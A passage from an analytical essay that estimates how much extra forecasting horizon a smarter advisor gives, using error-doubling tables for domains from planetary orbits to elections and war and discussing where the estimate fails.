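| Months ahead | Rival's error | Advisor's error | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 1% | 5 |
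| 6 | 25% | 3% | 22 |
| 12 | 100% | 12.5% | 87.5 |
| 18 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 21 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The difference is largest at 12 months, where the rival's forecasts fail. This supports Barak and Edelman's claim about middle distances, with a correction one commenter suggested, that the benefit of extra intelligence peaks there rather than the amount of intelligence a good forecast requires. The distance at which extra intelligence helps most also depends on the rival, and is further ahead when the rival is better.

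### Six domains

The next table applies the estimate to six domains, assuming inputs eight times better. Entries marked M come from observations, scored forecasts or published experiments. Those marked E are rough estimates made for this comparison.

| Domain | What sets the horizon | Present horizon | Extra horizon | Do opponents respond? | Useful head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary orbits | Very slow chaos | Centuries, for eclipses (M) | About 10 million years (E) | No | None of practical value (E) |
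| Number of old people | Deaths and migration | Decades (E) | A few years (E) | Rarely, over years (E) | A few years (E) |
| Large weather systems | Errors spreading between scales | About 10 useful days (M) | 3 to 5 days (M, in simulations) | The weather doesn't | 3 to 5 days (E) |
| Share prices | Traders using the same information | Slight skill over a month (M) | Days to weeks (E) | Yes, often within days (E) | Days (E) |
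| Elections | Changes of opinion and campaign events | 3 to 5 years at most, for political questions generally (M) | 3 to 9 months (E) | Yes, within about a month (E) | About a month (E) |
| War between states | Leaders' decisions, secrecy and accidents | No reliable measurement | 3 to 9 months (E) | Yes, within weeks or months (E) | Weeks to months (E) |

The estimate assumes that errors double about every 3.5 million years for planets and every one to three months for elections and wars. The figure for elections and wars is a guess, which can be weakly checked against Tetlock's finding that superforecasters were more accurate at 300 days than ordinary forecasters were at 100. If the superforecasters' advantage came from starting with errors a quarter as large, their errors would double twice in the extra 200 days, which gives a doubling time of about 100 days. If their initial errors were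 half as large, the doubling time would be 200 days, and if they were an eighth as large, it would be about 67.

Weather is the only one of the six domains where experiments can test the formula, and it is also the one where scientists understand error growth best. Zhang and colleagues' simulations showed smaller gains than the formula predicts.

An advisor's advantage can last much longer than any single forecast remains useful, provided rivals don't obtain an equally good advisor. A campaign that receives new advice every week could stay a month ahead of its opponents until election day, and a trading firm can profit for decades from forecasts that are each useful for a few days.

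### Changing the assumptions

The doubling time and the quality of the advisor's inputs are both uncertain for political events, so this table uses a wide range of values for each. It gives the extra horizon before rivals respond.

| Errors double every | Inputs 2 times better | Inputs 8 times better | Inputs 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 9 months | 2.5 years |
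| Year | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |

If rivals need six months to notice and respond, the useful period is six months in six of the nine cases, and a better advisor would add nothing in those cases. If they need three years, their response shortens the useful period only in the bottom right-hand case. For many users, hiding what they are doing could therefore help more than improving the advisor.

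Errors may also not double at all. Share prices behave more like a random walk, in which each day adds a new, unpredictable step. If the initial error is δ₀ and each month adds s² to the average squared error, the forecast fails when

δ₀² + s²T = Δ²

where Δ is the largest tolerable error and T is the horizon. Suppose Δ is twice δ₀ and the horizon is three months. Inputs eight times better extend it to just under four months, and perfect inputs extend it to exactly four. If errors doubled every three months instead, the same eightfold improvement would extend the horizon from three months to twelve. The gain is either one month or nine, depending on how the errors grow, and for most social questions nobody has measured that. The small gains in the table for share prices and population reflect the random-walk case.

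### Where the estimate fails

The method can't handle new technologies, because an advisor may be able to invent a technology that others can only try to forecast. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, a gene-editing technique based on part of the bacterial immune system. Scientists had known of that part since the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. An advisor that had suggested the idea at the start might have put its user decades ahead. Amodei estimates that biology produces about one major discovery of this kind a year, and thinks enough talented researchers could increase that rate tenfold.

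He has in mind AI systems that direct experiments and work on their own for weeks, so an advisor that only answers questions would probably speed things up less. Cells grow at the same rate for everyone, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Rivals' responses still limit the advantage from an invention, but how long it lasts depends on how quickly they can copy the invention. They might copy a published drug formula within months and a secret manufacturing process only after many years.

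The estimate also fails when the user helps to create the outcome. A government building a railway can forecast the opening date better than an outsider with the same information, because it can hire more workers when construction falls behind. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argued that no agent can control more than it can predict. This is true of each step, since a builder who can't predict the effect of extra workers can't rely on them to correct a delay. But a series of short predictions can be enough to reach a distant goal, so the doubling time of uncorrected errors is a poor guide to how far ahead the user can plan. If a rival is trying to stop the railway, the estimate may instead be too optimistic.

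Nobody can measure how quickly errors grow in forecasts of rare events. If a country fights a major war once every 50 years on average, collecting 30 cases would take 1,500 years of its history, or 30 years of records from 50 countries. Pooling countries assumes that their wars start for similar reasons and that those reasons don't change. Even then, 30 cases would barely distinguish a forecaster who sees wars coming a year ahead from one who sees them two years ahead. The table's entries for war are therefore the least reliable, although a government would most want an advisor for decisions about war.
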